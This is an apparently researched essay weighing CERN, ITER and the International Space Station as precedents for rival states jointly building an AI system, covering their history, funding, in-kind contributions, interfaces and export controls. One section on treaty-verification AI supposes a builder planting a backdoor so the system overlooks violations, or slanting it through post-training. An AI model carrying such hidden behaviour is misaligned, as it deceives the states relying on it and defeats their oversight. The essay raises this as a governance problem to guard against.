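# CERN, ITER and the International Space Station as precedents for jointly built AI

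## The three projects and the idea of a shared AI

CERN, ITER and the International Space Station are large scientific installations that groups of states have paid for and built together. CERN is a particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, and the station is an inhabited laboratory in low Earth orbit. Some of the states involved had been enemies not long before they signed, and relations between others have deteriorated badly since. People who want governments to develop advanced AI jointly therefore cite the three projects, often together, as evidence that rival states can do so.

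CERN, ITER and the International Space Station have less in common than grouping them together suggests. CERN's members pay into a common budget, which the organisation uses to build its machines. ITER's members mostly send finished parts. The station is a set of nationally owned modules joined in orbit.

### CERN

Twelve European states signed the CERN convention in 1953, and it entered into force on 29 September 1954. The signatories included France and West Germany, eight years after the end of the war in Europe, and communist Yugoslavia, which left in 1961. CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25 members, the newest being Estonia (2024) and Slovenia (2025). Associate members, which include India, Pakistan and Ukraine, pay less and have fewer rights. The United States and Japan are observers. China, Iran and more than forty other states have co-operation agreements. In March 2022, a month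 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's Council suspended the observer status of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre in Dubna, Russia.

CERN sets each member's payment in proportion to its net national income. The members' total for 2026 is 1.23 billion Swiss francs, according to CERN's *2026 annual contributions*, with Germany paying 20.4 per cent, the United Kingdom 15.1 and France 13.0. Much of the budget goes on the accelerators. CERN pays only part of the cost of the experiments that use them, and funding agencies from member and non-member states pay the rest. This is how American physicists became so prominent at CERN even though the United States is not a member. The CERN physicist Tsesmelis (2024) presented figures showing that American institutes had 2,007 users at CERN at the end of 2023, more than any member state, and that Russian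 institutes still had 779.

CERN is a weak precedent for co-operation between two hostile great powers. Neither the United States nor China has a vote in its Council, and most of its founding states were aligned with the West or neutral during the Cold War.

### ITER

ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a gas of charged particles at about 150 million degrees Celsius so that hydrogen nuclei fuse. It aims to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will not generate electricity. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, has seven parties: China, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom, through which the European Union takes part), India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. It entered into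 force in October 2007, and all seven are still members. Switzerland returned to the European contingent on 1 January 2026, while the United Kingdom, which had also taken part through Euratom, left after Brexit. Russia has kept its role despite EU sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported in September.

Europe bears 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and the other six members 9.1 per cent each, according to ITER. The total cost is less certain. The estimate based on the 2001 design was €5 billion. Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) adds two later increases to the initial projection and arrives at roughly $20 billion, while BNN Bloomberg (2024) put the budget above $22 billion before the latest increase of about €5 billion. Yet in September 2025 the European Court of Auditors reported that Europe's obligations alone would cost €25.8 billion at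 2024 values, which is more than the Congressional Research Service's figure for the whole machine.

The cost figures for ITER differ because there is no single bill. Each member buys its parts from its own industry, in its own currency and at its own prices, and the project's managers decline to convert the total into one currency. They previously gave a rough figure of €13 billion, which assumed that all the manufacturing took place in Europe. The same rough method would now give more than €50 billion. Members with lower manufacturing costs will pay less than this implies, but the auditors' figure comes from a member's actual accounts and is the most reliable estimate.

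ITER is late as well as expensive. The 2016 plan scheduled first plasma for 2025. Under the 2024 plan, research operations begin in 2034, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, or in 2035, according to the auditors. Assembly is nonetheless well advanced. Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026) reports that crews lowered the seventh of nine tokamak modules into place on 25 and 26 November 2026, a lift of about 1,400 tonnes including the rigging, and that the last two should follow by the middle of 2027.

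### The International Space Station

The station began as a project among allies. In January 1984 the American president directed NASA, the US space agency, to put a permanently crewed station into orbit and invited "friends and allies" to take part. Canada, Japan and a group of European governments signed a first agreement with the United States in 1988. In December 1993 these partners invited Russia, which accepted eleven days later. All the partners, including Russia, signed the present agreement in Washington on 29 January 1998. The Dutch government published it as *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998).

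The station has five partners, because the eleven European governments named in the text act as one through the European Space Agency. Each partner owns the modules and equipment it provides, registers them as its own space objects and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals on board. The United States has the "lead role" in overall management. Crews have lived on the station since November 2000. Estimates of its cost depend on what they include, especially the shuttle flights, but the usual round figure is more than $100 billion.

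The International Space Station brings together two rivals, the United States and Russia, but China is not a partner. Of the three projects, only ITER has both the United States and China as full members. That makes it the closest precedent for an American–Chinese venture, but it also has the worst record of delays and cost overruns.

### The vocabulary of joint projects

Each project is based on an *intergovernmental agreement*, a treaty-level text that founds the project and sets the partners' rights and duties. The space station also has two lower levels of agreement. NASA signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the other partners, and the space agencies then made more detailed arrangements to carry out the memoranda. Each level must conform to the one above it, so the agencies can settle technical details without reopening the treaty.

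About nine-tenths of all contributions to ITER are *in-kind contributions*, meaning finished parts or services that a partner provides instead of money. The parts come in *work packages*, each a defined part of the project that one partner is responsible for delivering. ITER calls these packages Procurement Arrangements and has about 140 of them, according to its *FAQs*. Each is valued in a made-up currency, the ITER Unit of Account. One unit was worth €2,132.05 in 2025.

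Suppose a member agrees to supply a component valued at 1,000 units, or about €2.1 million. When the member reaches an agreed milestone, ITER's staff verify the paperwork and credit the units to its account. If the component costs €3 million to make, the member still receives 1,000 units and bears the difference. The *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) of Fusion for Energy, the agency that delivers Europe's share, confirm that the credit does not depend on the actual cost. This arrangement suits governments that fear paying for each other's mistakes. When the US Congress authorised American participation in 2005, it required that the United States not be liable for overruns on components made in other members' countries.

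An *interface* is the agreed boundary between two partners' parts, with the dimensions, signals and limits that each must respect. If one member makes a pump and another makes the pipe it feeds, the interface fixes the diameter, the pressure and the shape of the joint. Good interfaces let each side work without knowing much about the inside of the other's part, which is a major advantage when the other side is a rival. Interfaces also cost money. ITER's managers give the growth from four members to seven as one cause of the rising budget, because it multiplied the interfaces in the design. The number of possible pairs of members rose from six to twenty-one.

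The last two terms concern what may cross a border. *Dual-use* means useful for both civilian and military purposes. For example, a rocket that can carry a crew to orbit has much in common with one that can carry a warhead. *Export controls* are national laws that forbid sending certain goods or technical data abroad without a licence, and dual-use goods are one of their main targets. Joint projects have to work within these laws and may even add to them. ITER's governing Council can propose, by unanimous vote, that international export-control bodies add materials or technology to their lists.

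### How developers make a frontier model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power as technical inputs to such a model. Skilled people have to combine them.

Computing power comes from thousands of specialised chips, connected in a large data centre that needs a lot of electricity. A few companies dominate the design of the chips, the machines that print them and the plants that make them. This is why export controls work on chips, and why the United States has used them to keep advanced chips from China. The data consist of text, code and images, much of it from the internet, and material that people are paid to write or grade.

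In *pretraining*, the next stage, the model starts as a very large set of arbitrary numbers. A program shows it a passage, has it predict what follows, and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better, repeating this across an enormous body of text. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, this stage used the most computing power. Developers have since moved a growing share of that power to *post-training*, the later stages that shape how the model behaves. They train the model on chosen examples, then have people or other models score its answers and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training heavily influences what the model refuses, which authorities it defers to and how it weighs one claim against another. Anybody worried about a slant would look here first, though a slant can also enter through the pretraining data.

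Developers then test the model for skill, errors and dangerous behaviour. Finally, someone has to host it, which means loading it onto chips in a data centre and running it, often as many copies at once, to answer users' requests. The host can usually read these requests, and it can add instructions that users never see or switch to another version of the model without telling them.

Training an AI model produces a set of numbers called the *model weights*, and whoever holds a copy can run the model and modify it. Sastry and colleagues stress that chips are physical objects that can be kept from people, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and one person's use of them doesn't reduce anyone else's. A jointly built model would fit on a few disks, so a member with access to the weights could take a copy home, which no ITER member could do with the reactor.

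### The question

Two rival states with an arms-control treaty might want an AI system to search satellite images, declarations and sensor records for signs of cheating, or to draft settlement terms that both could accept. Either state might be able to build one, but the other would have good reason to refuse it. The builder could have planted a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions, and the system might then overlook certain violations. Even an honest builder could produce a system that favours its own side, because its engineers chose the data and graded the answers.

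Whether it would help for the two rivals to build the system together depends on two questions. The practical one is whether states can divide AI development into work packages with clean interfaces, as they did with a reactor and a space station. The harder one is whether the result would be *neutral*, meaning that neither rival built or controls it alone, it favours neither, and both can verify all of this.

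Joint building is only one of the things rivals could do about each other's AI, and the slogan "CERN for AI" tends to blur the differences between them. A state could let foreign experts inspect a finished model, much as nuclear inspectors visit plants they did not design. Rivals could also regulate AI without building it together. The French nuclear safety authority, for example, decides whether ITER may proceed from one stage to the next but contributes no parts. Or one state could share access to a system that it still owns. Similarly, an outside country may use a partner's module on the space station if all the partners agree, but it gets no say in how the module works. Sastry and colleagues include a "joint AI megaproject" among their illustrative policies, alongside a registry of chips and the monitoring of large computing jobs, but say they disagree among themselves about which of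 these would be desirable.

The case for going further than inspection is that a finished AI model is hard to inspect. An engineer can measure a magnet and know whether it meets the specification, but nobody can yet read a model's weights and say with confidence everything the model will do. A rival who sees only the finished model therefore learns less than an inspector of machinery would. A partner who was present while the other side chose the data, ran the training and graded the answers has more evidence of how the model will behave.

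It is not clear how much more, because a partner with its own work package also has a place to hide something. The two states would also be teaching each other how to make a very important dual-use technology, and each might keep a copy of the weights. A state with its own copy would not have to rely on the other as host, but it could also retrain the copy for purposes outside the treaty.

Another difference is that states building an AI to check a treaty would need it to be fair, because it would be used to assess their own compliance. The partners in CERN, ITER and the station needed the hardware to work and the other partners to deliver, but they did not need a particle accelerator or a crew module to be fair.

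## Why rival states agreed to build together

### CERN and the Soviet laboratories

In 1950 no European government would pay for a particle accelerator that could compete with the American ones. Physicists wanted to share the cost, and politicians wanted joint ventures that would make European unity visible. Kowarski (1961), who had helped to plan the laboratory, described it in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* as the product of these two wishes.

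Nuclear physics was the obvious subject because the atomic bomb had made governments willing to fund it, but also secretive about it. According to Kowarski, the founders chose high-energy particle physics because it was close enough to uranium fission to benefit each country's own atomic programme, but far enough from it to escape the secrecy. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) then ruled out any "work for military requirements" and required the laboratory to publish its results. Even so, part of CERN's appeal to governments was its closeness to a subject of obvious military importance.

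The founders also kept the first commitment small. In February 1952 eleven governments set up a provisional organisation that would only draw up plans. The physicists advising them had estimated its cost at $200,000 to $250,000, and every member would receive all the drawings. Within three months, enough governments had ratified the agreement for the organisation to start work. By the time the governments had to decide on the laboratory itself, their officials had been working together for more than a year.

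CERN reconciled France and West Germany, but it did not reconcile East and West. The American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed regional laboratories at a UNESCO conference in June 1950. According to UNESCO, he explained that the United States could no longer keep absolute secrecy after the Soviet bomb test of 1949, and was ready to help Europe rebuild its nuclear physics. He had also endorsed an American report on using science to contain communism in Europe, according to Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto's *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*. When UNESCO invited its European members to discuss the laboratory in 1951, those in Eastern Europe did not reply. Yugoslavia did join, but it had broken with Stalin and wanted closer ties with the West, as a historian of science notes in the Shells and Pebbles essay *CERN* (2025).

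In 1955 Soviet delegates informally proposed joining CERN, which had suspended new admissions for at least two years. The Soviet ministry responsible for nuclear weapons saw CERN as an American scheme anyway and suggested a rival institute. In March 1956 eleven socialist states, including China, founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow, taking over laboratories that had been secret military facilities. Its planners intended from the start to exchange staff with CERN. According to CERN's archives, its member states agreed in December 1959, on condition that the exchanges were reciprocal. Three physicists from Dubna went to Geneva for six months the following summer.

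A much larger bargain followed in 1967, when a new Soviet accelerator near Serpukhov reached an energy of 76 gigaelectronvolts, compared with 28 for CERN's best machine. The Europeans wanted to do experiments at Serpukhov, and the Soviet physicists wanted European instruments, especially a new device for separating different kinds of particle. Under an agreement of 4 July, CERN supplied the separator and the beam-extraction equipment, and mixed teams built, tested and used them.

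The first joint experiments were complete by the end of 1968, a few months after Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia. Physics Today's *CERN‐Serpukhov Collaboration Yields Data on Particle Yields* (1969) described this as the first time Western and Soviet scientists had worked on an instrument with parts from both sides.

The equipment for Serpukhov had to pass the export controls of CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Hof and colleagues found that Switzerland interpreted the rules generously and that other European governments quickly gave permission. The United States blocked a laser and some similar equipment, so the staff at Serpukhov had to find replacements.

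CERN's terms for working with the Soviets changed once it had more to offer. By 1975 it was building an accelerator designed for 300 gigaelectronvolts, and when Soviet physicists wanted access, CERN asked them for money. Such co-operation outlasted the Soviet Union and continued until CERN ended its agreement with Russia in 2024.

### ITER and the Geneva summit

Fusion scientists on both sides had exchanged results since the late 1950s, and Western laboratories had copied the tokamak, a Soviet invention. In 1978, American, Soviet, European and Japanese teams began studying a joint reactor called INTOR. They met in Vienna two to four times a year, but according to ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva*, the project was loosely organised and never reached the design phase.

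*Evgeny Velikhov* (Petrov, 2015) is an interview with the physicist who had headed the Soviet fusion programme since 1973 and who revived the idea of a joint reactor. Velikhov recalled that relations cooled after the war in Afghanistan began, and that Western governments started talks on fusion without Moscow in 1982. Those talks stalled. After Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, Velikhov persuaded him to propose the reactor to the French president, François Mitterrand, who liked the idea and recommended it to the Americans. The US energy and state departments supported it, but the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and his deputy Richard Perle strongly opposed it.

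When Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan first met, in Geneva in November 1985, they ended their joint statement with a call for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" on fusion. Both wanted to reduce Cold War tensions, and a joint reactor was a good symbol of that intention. Cooperation also brought scientific gains. The leader of the American INTOR team told The Christian Science Monitor that Soviet scientists had produced important ideas the United States would not otherwise have had (*Geneva summit fuels hopes for tapping fire of the stars*, 1985).

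In a fact sheet issued that day, *Magnetic Fusion Research* (1985), the White House explained why the risk was small. Fusion might supply energy in "the mid-to-late twenty-first century". Scientists in many countries already understood the basic principles, and the Soviet Union had built advanced devices. CoCom's export limits would continue to apply. Reagan was therefore offering to share knowledge that the Soviet Union largely had already and that nobody could sell for decades.

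ITER's early stages were also cheap. About 50 physicists and engineers worked on the concept at Garching, near Munich, from 1988 to 1990, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, which hosted them. About 240 people then spent six years on the detailed design at Garching, Naka in Japan, and San Diego. The Soviet Union broke up between the two phases, and Russia took its place in the project.

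In 1998, as construction approached, Congress ordered the Department of Energy to withdraw from ITER, according to the National Academies. Europe, Japan and Russia continued with a reduced design. The problem was weak support for fusion in Congress, not American relations with Russia. Congress had been cutting fusion research for years and had twice rejected proposals for a new tokamak at home, according to *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D* in Issues in Science and Technology.

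Those cuts later gave the United States a reason to rejoin ITER. A domestic tokamak that significantly advanced the field would have cost at least a billion dollars, while a tenth of ITER, then priced at about €4 billion, would cost about €400 million. When the United States announced on 30 January 2003 that it would rejoin, the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Announces U.S. to Join Negotiations on Major International Fusion* presented the project as a cost-effective way to continue fusion research. In his *Statement on Joining the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor Collaboration* (2003), President George W. Bush emphasised energy security and cleaner air. The US contribution grew well beyond €400 million, passing $2.9 billion by the end of 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service.

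China applied to join in the same month. Its science minister offered "a major contribution to the project in the form of material or funding", according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *USA and China join ITER international cooperation* (2003). The proposed share was again about 10 per cent. In return, China would get a place in the leading fusion project and work for its own industry. South Korea and India followed, and after a long dispute over the site, all seven members signed the agreement in 2006.

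### The space station before and after 1993

American and Soviet crews had docked their spacecraft in orbit in 1975, but when the United States sought partners for its space station in 1984, it invited only friends and allies. The Soviet Union had space stations of its own, and the American station was partly a response to them.

The allies wanted access to a permanent laboratory in orbit, on better terms than before. Europe had built Spacelab, a laboratory that flew inside the space shuttle, under arrangements that let NASA impose changes, so the European Space Agency lost control of its own costs and schedule. *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement*, by the agency lawyers Ferrazzani and Farand, describes the talks that began in 1986. The United States at first wanted jurisdiction over the whole station and a separate agreement with each partner.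 The others resisted, and by the end of 1987 the United States had accepted a single agreement. The Europeans also won the phrase "genuine partnership", meaning that each partner would control its own programme.

CERN had excluded all military work, but the space station partners could not agree to do the same. In letters exchanged in 1988, they agreed that each partner could decide what counted as a peaceful purpose in its own laboratory, and could refuse another partner's experiment if it judged the purpose not to be peaceful.

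By 1993 NASA had spent about $10 billion and redesigned the station half a dozen times without launching any of it. That June the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the project. The new Clinton administration had already proposed bringing in Russia. American officials expected this to save $2 billion and open the station 15 months early, according to Government Executive's 1998 report *Out of Orbit*. By the time of the report, Russian participation was clearly adding costs and delays instead.

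Russia's experience with long missions was a better reason. By the end of 1988, two cosmonauts had spent a year on the Soviet station Mir, while the longest American spaceflight had lasted 84 days. The partners cited this experience in the preamble to their 1998 agreement, the *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie*.

The United States also worried that Russian rocket technology might spread. Engineers who had designed missiles and launchers were earning very little or nothing, and American officials feared that some would sell their skills to states trying to build missiles. Work on a civilian station would give them a reason to stay in Russia.

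The space station gave Russia something to gain from giving up part of a rocket-engine contract with India. In 1991 the Russian company Glavkosmos agreed to sell India's space agency engines that burn liquid hydrogen, along with the technology to make them. The United States regarded the deal as a breach of international limits on missile technology, and in May 1992 it imposed sanctions on both organisations. In July 1993 Russia agreed to supply finished engines without the manufacturing technology. That September Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed a statement on joint work in space and a separate memorandum in which Russia accepted missile-export limits.

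Russia badly needed the money. Its space industry had lost most of its state funding, and *Out of Orbit* describes suppliers and factory workers going unpaid even after the station agreement. Joining also let Russia keep a human spaceflight programme it could no longer afford alone, and gave it a leading role in the new station. William Readdy, an astronaut who had run NASA's operations at the Russian training centre, told *Government Executive* that the project was as much about "swords-to-plowshares" as about science. He thought NASA would have had less trouble with Congress if it had admitted this from the start.

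Admitting Russia took three years of negotiation. The 1988 agreement had no clause for new members, so the partners first tried to make only essential amendments. They held fifteen rounds of talks between April 1994 and December 1996, according to Ferrazzani and Farand, and eventually replaced the whole text.

### Shuttle–Mir as a paid trial

While the lawyers negotiated, NASA and the Russian Space Agency practised working together. NASA paid the Russian agency $400 million under a contract mainly for time and services on Mir. Between March 1995 and June 1998, seven American astronauts lived on Mir in turn, and the shuttle docked with it nine times.

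The programme let each side see directly how the other worked before either depended on the other for a station of its own. Russian and American engineers had to make the shuttle dock with Mir, a station it was not originally designed to visit. Astronauts learned to live on long missions under Russian direction. They also saw Russian equipment at its worst when a fire broke out on Mir in February 1997 and a cargo craft hit the station in June, puncturing one of its modules.

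NASA carried on after both accidents. Gretchen McClain, one of its managers for the new station, told Government Executive that the experience with Mir had shown it was wise to bring the Russians in. She had an interest in saying so, but that experience did give NASA far more evidence about its partner than documents could have. The payments also brought the Russian programme dollars when it needed them most.

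Neither side could easily walk away from the Shuttle–Mir trial, because Russia needed the fees and the Clinton administration had already made the partnership part of its foreign policy. Even so, the trial exposed practical problems while the two sides could still change procedures and designs. CERN's founders had used a cheap planning organisation for a similar purpose.

### China outside the station

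In April 2011 Congress passed a spending law with a clause that forbids NASA and the White House science office to spend money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorises it. The clause is known as the Wolf Amendment after Frank Wolf, the congressman who wrote it. Wolf objected to China's human-rights record and feared that China would acquire American technology.

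Congress has renewed the restriction in later spending laws. Newer versions allow exceptions if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that an activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology. In 2023 NASA used this exception to let American researchers apply to study lunar samples that a Chinese spacecraft had collected.

The amendment made an invitation to China very unlikely, although it does not forbid multilateral projects. It could not have been the original reason for China's absence from the station, since the partners had signed their agreement thirteen years earlier. China launched the first module of its own station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and has kept crews on it continuously since June 2022. Exclusion may have protected some American technology, but it did not stop China from building a station, and it left NASA with no role in that station.

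The restriction also does not cover the Department of Energy, which manages American participation in ITER, so the United States and China have continued to build a reactor together while American law restricts cooperation between their space agencies. Congress reaffirmed American participation in ITER in 2020, nine years after it passed the Wolf Amendment.

### Distant benefits, better relations and competition for partners

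One explanation for these agreements is that rivals share technology when its benefits are distant and not military. This fits ITER well, and it fits the contrast between American policy on fusion and on space, since a partner that learns about fusion magnets is less threatening than one that learns about rockets. But distant benefits also make a project easy to leave. Congress withdrew from ITER in 1998 without affecting the American electricity supply.

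The space station fits this explanation badly. Governments expected to use it within a decade, and much of the technology was dual-use. Washington co-operated partly to keep militarily valuable Russian rocketry from spreading. Serpukhov is also a partial exception, because the experimenters had results within two years, although the physics had no direct military use.

Another explanation is that states co-operate after their rivalry has eased. This fits France and West Germany at CERN, and Russia's entry into the space station two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. It fits CERN's dealings with Soviet laboratories less well. The first Dubna physicists arrived in Geneva two months after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the co-operation continued through the Cuban missile crisis and the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

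The 1985 Geneva summit is harder to classify. Velikhov agreed that improving relations had given the fusion project its momentum, but relations had only just begun to improve, and Reagan and Gorbachev were using the project to improve them further. Better relations also cannot explain why the United States left ITER in 1998, when it was already building a space station with Russia.

Neither explanation offers much encouragement for joint AI development by the United States and China, because AI already has commercial and military uses and their rivalry has not eased. Washington also wanted to stop Russian expertise from spreading, and the United States and China might likewise want to keep dangerous AI capabilities from others. But Russia was short of money in 1993, so the United States could pay it to co-operate, which it could not do with China.

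Hof and colleagues offer a different account of the accelerator agreements, in which states competed for partners. American officials watched CERN gain access to Serpukhov and feared losing their country's lead in physics. In November 1970 the United States signed its own exchange agreement with the Soviet Union, with seven scientists going each way. Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, also proposed that Americans and Soviets study the next generation of accelerators without the Europeans. His Soviet counterpart refused because Moscow gained more from working with both the United States and Western Europe.

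Hostility sometimes encouraged co-operation because a state that stayed out could see its competitors gain from joining. This is a weaker explanation of why states build together. Physicists from all three sides spent years discussing a jointly owned "world accelerator", and in 1974 the director of the main American laboratory proposed merging it with CERN and Serpukhov under one council. The governments kept exchanging scientists and equipment, but they never built the joint machine.

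## How the hardware was divided among partners

The International Space Station's partners divided the hardware by whole modules. ITER's members often had several countries make pieces of the same component. CERN bought its accelerator out of its common budget, and physics institutes in many countries divided up the detectors around it.

How the hardware is divided affects how much the partners must tell each other and how far one partner's mistake can spread. Two space station modules that meet at a hatch need a fairly short list of shared dimensions, but two pieces of ITER's welded steel vessel, each as tall as a five-storey building, have to match along their whole height.

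### Modules on the space station

The 1998 station agreement divides the station into *elements*, which are modules and other major hardware. According to the annex to the *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie*, Canada provides robotic equipment, and Europe and Japan each provide a laboratory and supply craft. Russia and the United States provide the basic modules on which the other elements depend, and their own laboratories. The annex gives each partner only a few lines and leaves the details to NASA's memoranda with the other agencies.

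Europe's laboratory, Columbus, is a typical element. Article 8 made the European Space Agency (ESA) responsible for designing and developing it, and ESA chose and paid the contractors, mainly in Germany and Italy. Under Article 7, NASA set the safety requirements for the whole station, and ESA worked out the detailed requirements for Columbus. ESA could decide alone on any design question that concerned only Columbus and was not covered by the agreed programme documents. It had to notify the other partners if it planned a significant change that might affect them, and any of them could ask for consultations.

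A shuttle carried Columbus into orbit in February 2008, and the crew attached it to Harmony, an American connecting module. Under Articles 5 and 6, ESA still owns Columbus and Europe keeps jurisdiction over it. If an American astronaut invents something in Columbus, patent law treats Europe as the place of invention. ESA keeps 51 per cent of the laboratory's research capacity. NASA gets 46.7 per cent and Canada 2.3 per cent, in return for power, cooling, robotics and other services.

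To join Columbus to Harmony, NASA and ESA had to agree on the ring of bolts, the hatch, the voltage, the cooling-water connections, the air flow and the data signals. They also agreed on a standard equipment rack, so that crews could move experiments between laboratories. ESA's contractors could keep their manufacturing methods private unless safety or assembly depended on them. The Russian modules run on 28 volts and the American ones on about 120, so converters sit between them.

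Some space station modules were built by one partner and belong to another. Harmony belongs to the United States, but Italian companies built it under a European contract, and ESA handed it over in exchange for the launch of Columbus. The agreement encourages such barter because the partners wanted to send each other as little money as possible.

Zarya, the first module in orbit, is a more important mixed case because it involved the two former enemies. The Khrunichev company in Moscow built it, and a Russian rocket launched it in November 1998, but the United States paid for it and owns it. According to GAO's *Space Station* (1999), a report by the US Congress's auditors, a contract governed Russian procedures on Zarya, while NASA had to rely on agreements between the two agencies for hardware that Russia paid for. The United States was therefore a customer as well as a partner on Zarya.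 When Russia's own Service Module ran late, NASA had Zarya modified to help cover the gap.

Russia had much more freedom with the Service Module. Its windows had two layers instead of the four in the American design, which every other partner adopted. Astronauts could not replace a damaged Russian window in orbit and would have had to cover it with a metal shield. NASA officials told GAO that the Russians had based the module on Mir and saw their years of flying Mir as proof that the design was robust. But the new station would have about eight times Mir's surface area, so debris was more likely to hit it.

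Each partner could choose its own windows, but all the partners shared the risk of debris puncturing the station. When Russia joined, they agreed that the station should have an 81 per cent chance of going ten years without a puncture, based on 90 per cent for the American segment multiplied by 90 per cent for the Russian one. If one segment reached only 80 per cent and the other 90, the total would fall to 72 per cent. The partners later lowered the requirement to 76 per cent, but in 1999 the station still failed to meet it because of the Russian hardware. NASA planned to waive the requirement for the Service Module's launch and add shielding in orbit about three and a half years later.

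### The Apollo–Soyuz docking system

American and Soviet engineers designed a way to dock their spacecraft together long before they shared a station. In the spring of 1970, Philip Handler of the US National Academy of Sciences told Soviet colleagues about *Marooned*, a Hollywood film in which a cosmonaut helps to save stranded American astronauts. Soviet and American spacecraft could not dock with each other at the time. That October, NASA engineers went to Moscow to discuss a common docking system.

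At the time, both countries docked spacecraft by inserting a probe on the active craft into a cone on the passive one. This worked well when one country planned both halves of a mission, but in an emergency, two craft with probes could not have docked, even if they came from the same country. The probe and cone also blocked the middle of the passage, so the crew had to remove them or swing them aside before anyone could pass through.

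Caldwell Johnson of NASA and Vladimir Syromyatnikov, the leading Soviet docking engineer, led the work on a replacement. Their teams put the mechanism around the rim of the hatch and gave both spacecraft a movable ring with three guide plates. Engineers call such a system *androgynous* because neither half is permanently the plug or the socket.

Before docking, the active craft extended its ring and the passive craft kept its ring retracted. As the two met, the guide plates slid between each other and aligned the rings. Latches on the active ring then caught the passive craft, while shock absorbers behind the ring damped the remaining movement. The active craft then retracted its ring, drawing the craft together until hooks around both rims locked and the seals met. To exchange roles, the crews extended the other ring.

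By the end of 1971 the American and Soviet teams had agreed on the number and shape of the guides and on the basic arrangement of rings and latches. The two docking mechanisms had to match wherever they touched, and each had to withstand the agreed loads, but each side could choose its own design for the parts behind the ring. The Americans absorbed the shock with hydraulic cylinders, as on the earlier Apollo probe, and the Soviets used an electromechanical system of gears and brakes. The teams tested two-fifths-scale models together in Moscow in December 1972 and full-size mechanisms in Houston in 1973.

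Both sides had practical reasons to want this symmetry. Any craft with the new system could rescue any other, whichever country had launched it. If one craft's ring would not extend, the other could take the active role. Symmetry also avoided an argument about which country would fly the passive craft, and it let each side build and test a complete mechanism without depending on the other for half the design.

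The two countries' other contributions to the Apollo-Soyuz mission were less symmetrical. Apollo crews breathed pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz carried ordinary air at normal pressure. A cosmonaut who moved straight into Apollo would have risked decompression sickness. The United States therefore built a docking module to serve as an airlock, and the Soviet Union lowered the pressure in Soyuz to about two-thirds of normal.

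The two craft docked on 17 July 1975 with Apollo's mechanism active. Two days later they separated and docked again with Soyuz's mechanism active. No American and Soviet craft docked again before the Soviet Union collapsed, but later Russian versions of the design joined the shuttle to Mir and Zarya to Unity, the first American module of the International Space Station. In 2010 the station's partners published a common docking standard based on the same principle of specifying the surfaces that meet and leaving the mechanism behind them to each builder.

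### CERN's accelerator and its detectors

CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, is a 27-kilometre ring that began operating in 2008. CERN wrote the specifications, placed most of the contracts with companies and owned what they delivered. No member state had its own section of the ring. This makes sense for an accelerator because the beam has to pass through every magnet, so one bad section stops the whole machine.

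Several non-member states contributed parts to the ring of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In 1997 the United States agreed to provide $531 million, of which $200 million was for the accelerator and the rest for detectors. In March 2007 a support inside an American-built focusing magnet broke during a pressure test in the tunnel. The engineers had not allowed for the uneven force on the magnet in that test, and several design reviews had missed the mistake. Fermilab, the American laboratory that had built the magnet, worked with CERN on a repair that crews could carry out underground.

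Physicists divide the work of building detectors much more widely. A detector surrounds a point where the beams collide and records the particles that come out. One detector, the Compact Muon Solenoid (CMS), weighs about 14,000 tonnes. A *collaboration* of universities and laboratories designed it and divided up the construction, and CERN was one of many members.

The institutes proposed a design to a review committee at CERN, then agreed who would build which part, according to their skills and what their governments would pay for. A memorandum of understanding between CERN and the national funding agencies listed what each group would deliver and gave each item an agreed value in Swiss francs, excluding the salaries of the institutes' staff. The agencies also paid into a common fund for items everyone needed. The memorandum was not legally binding, so the collaboration relied on each group's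 reputation and its wish to take part in the research.

Laboratories in the United States, China and Russia, together with the international institute at Dubna, assembled the original 468 muon chambers at the two ends of the CMS detector. The chambers are flat, gas-filled boxes that track muons, particles that pass through most of the rest of the detector. Each chamber had to fit its place in the detector, run on the agreed gas and voltages, and send signals that the shared electronics could read.

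The CMS collaboration kept very little of the detector's design private. More than two thousand physicists sign a typical result, and they need to know how every part of the detector responds before they can trust the data. The groups therefore published detailed descriptions of their equipment. Industrial suppliers could disclose less. Plants in Russia and China grew the detector's nearly 76,000 lead-tungstate crystals, and physicists could accept or reject each crystal by measuring its size, light output and resistance to radiation.

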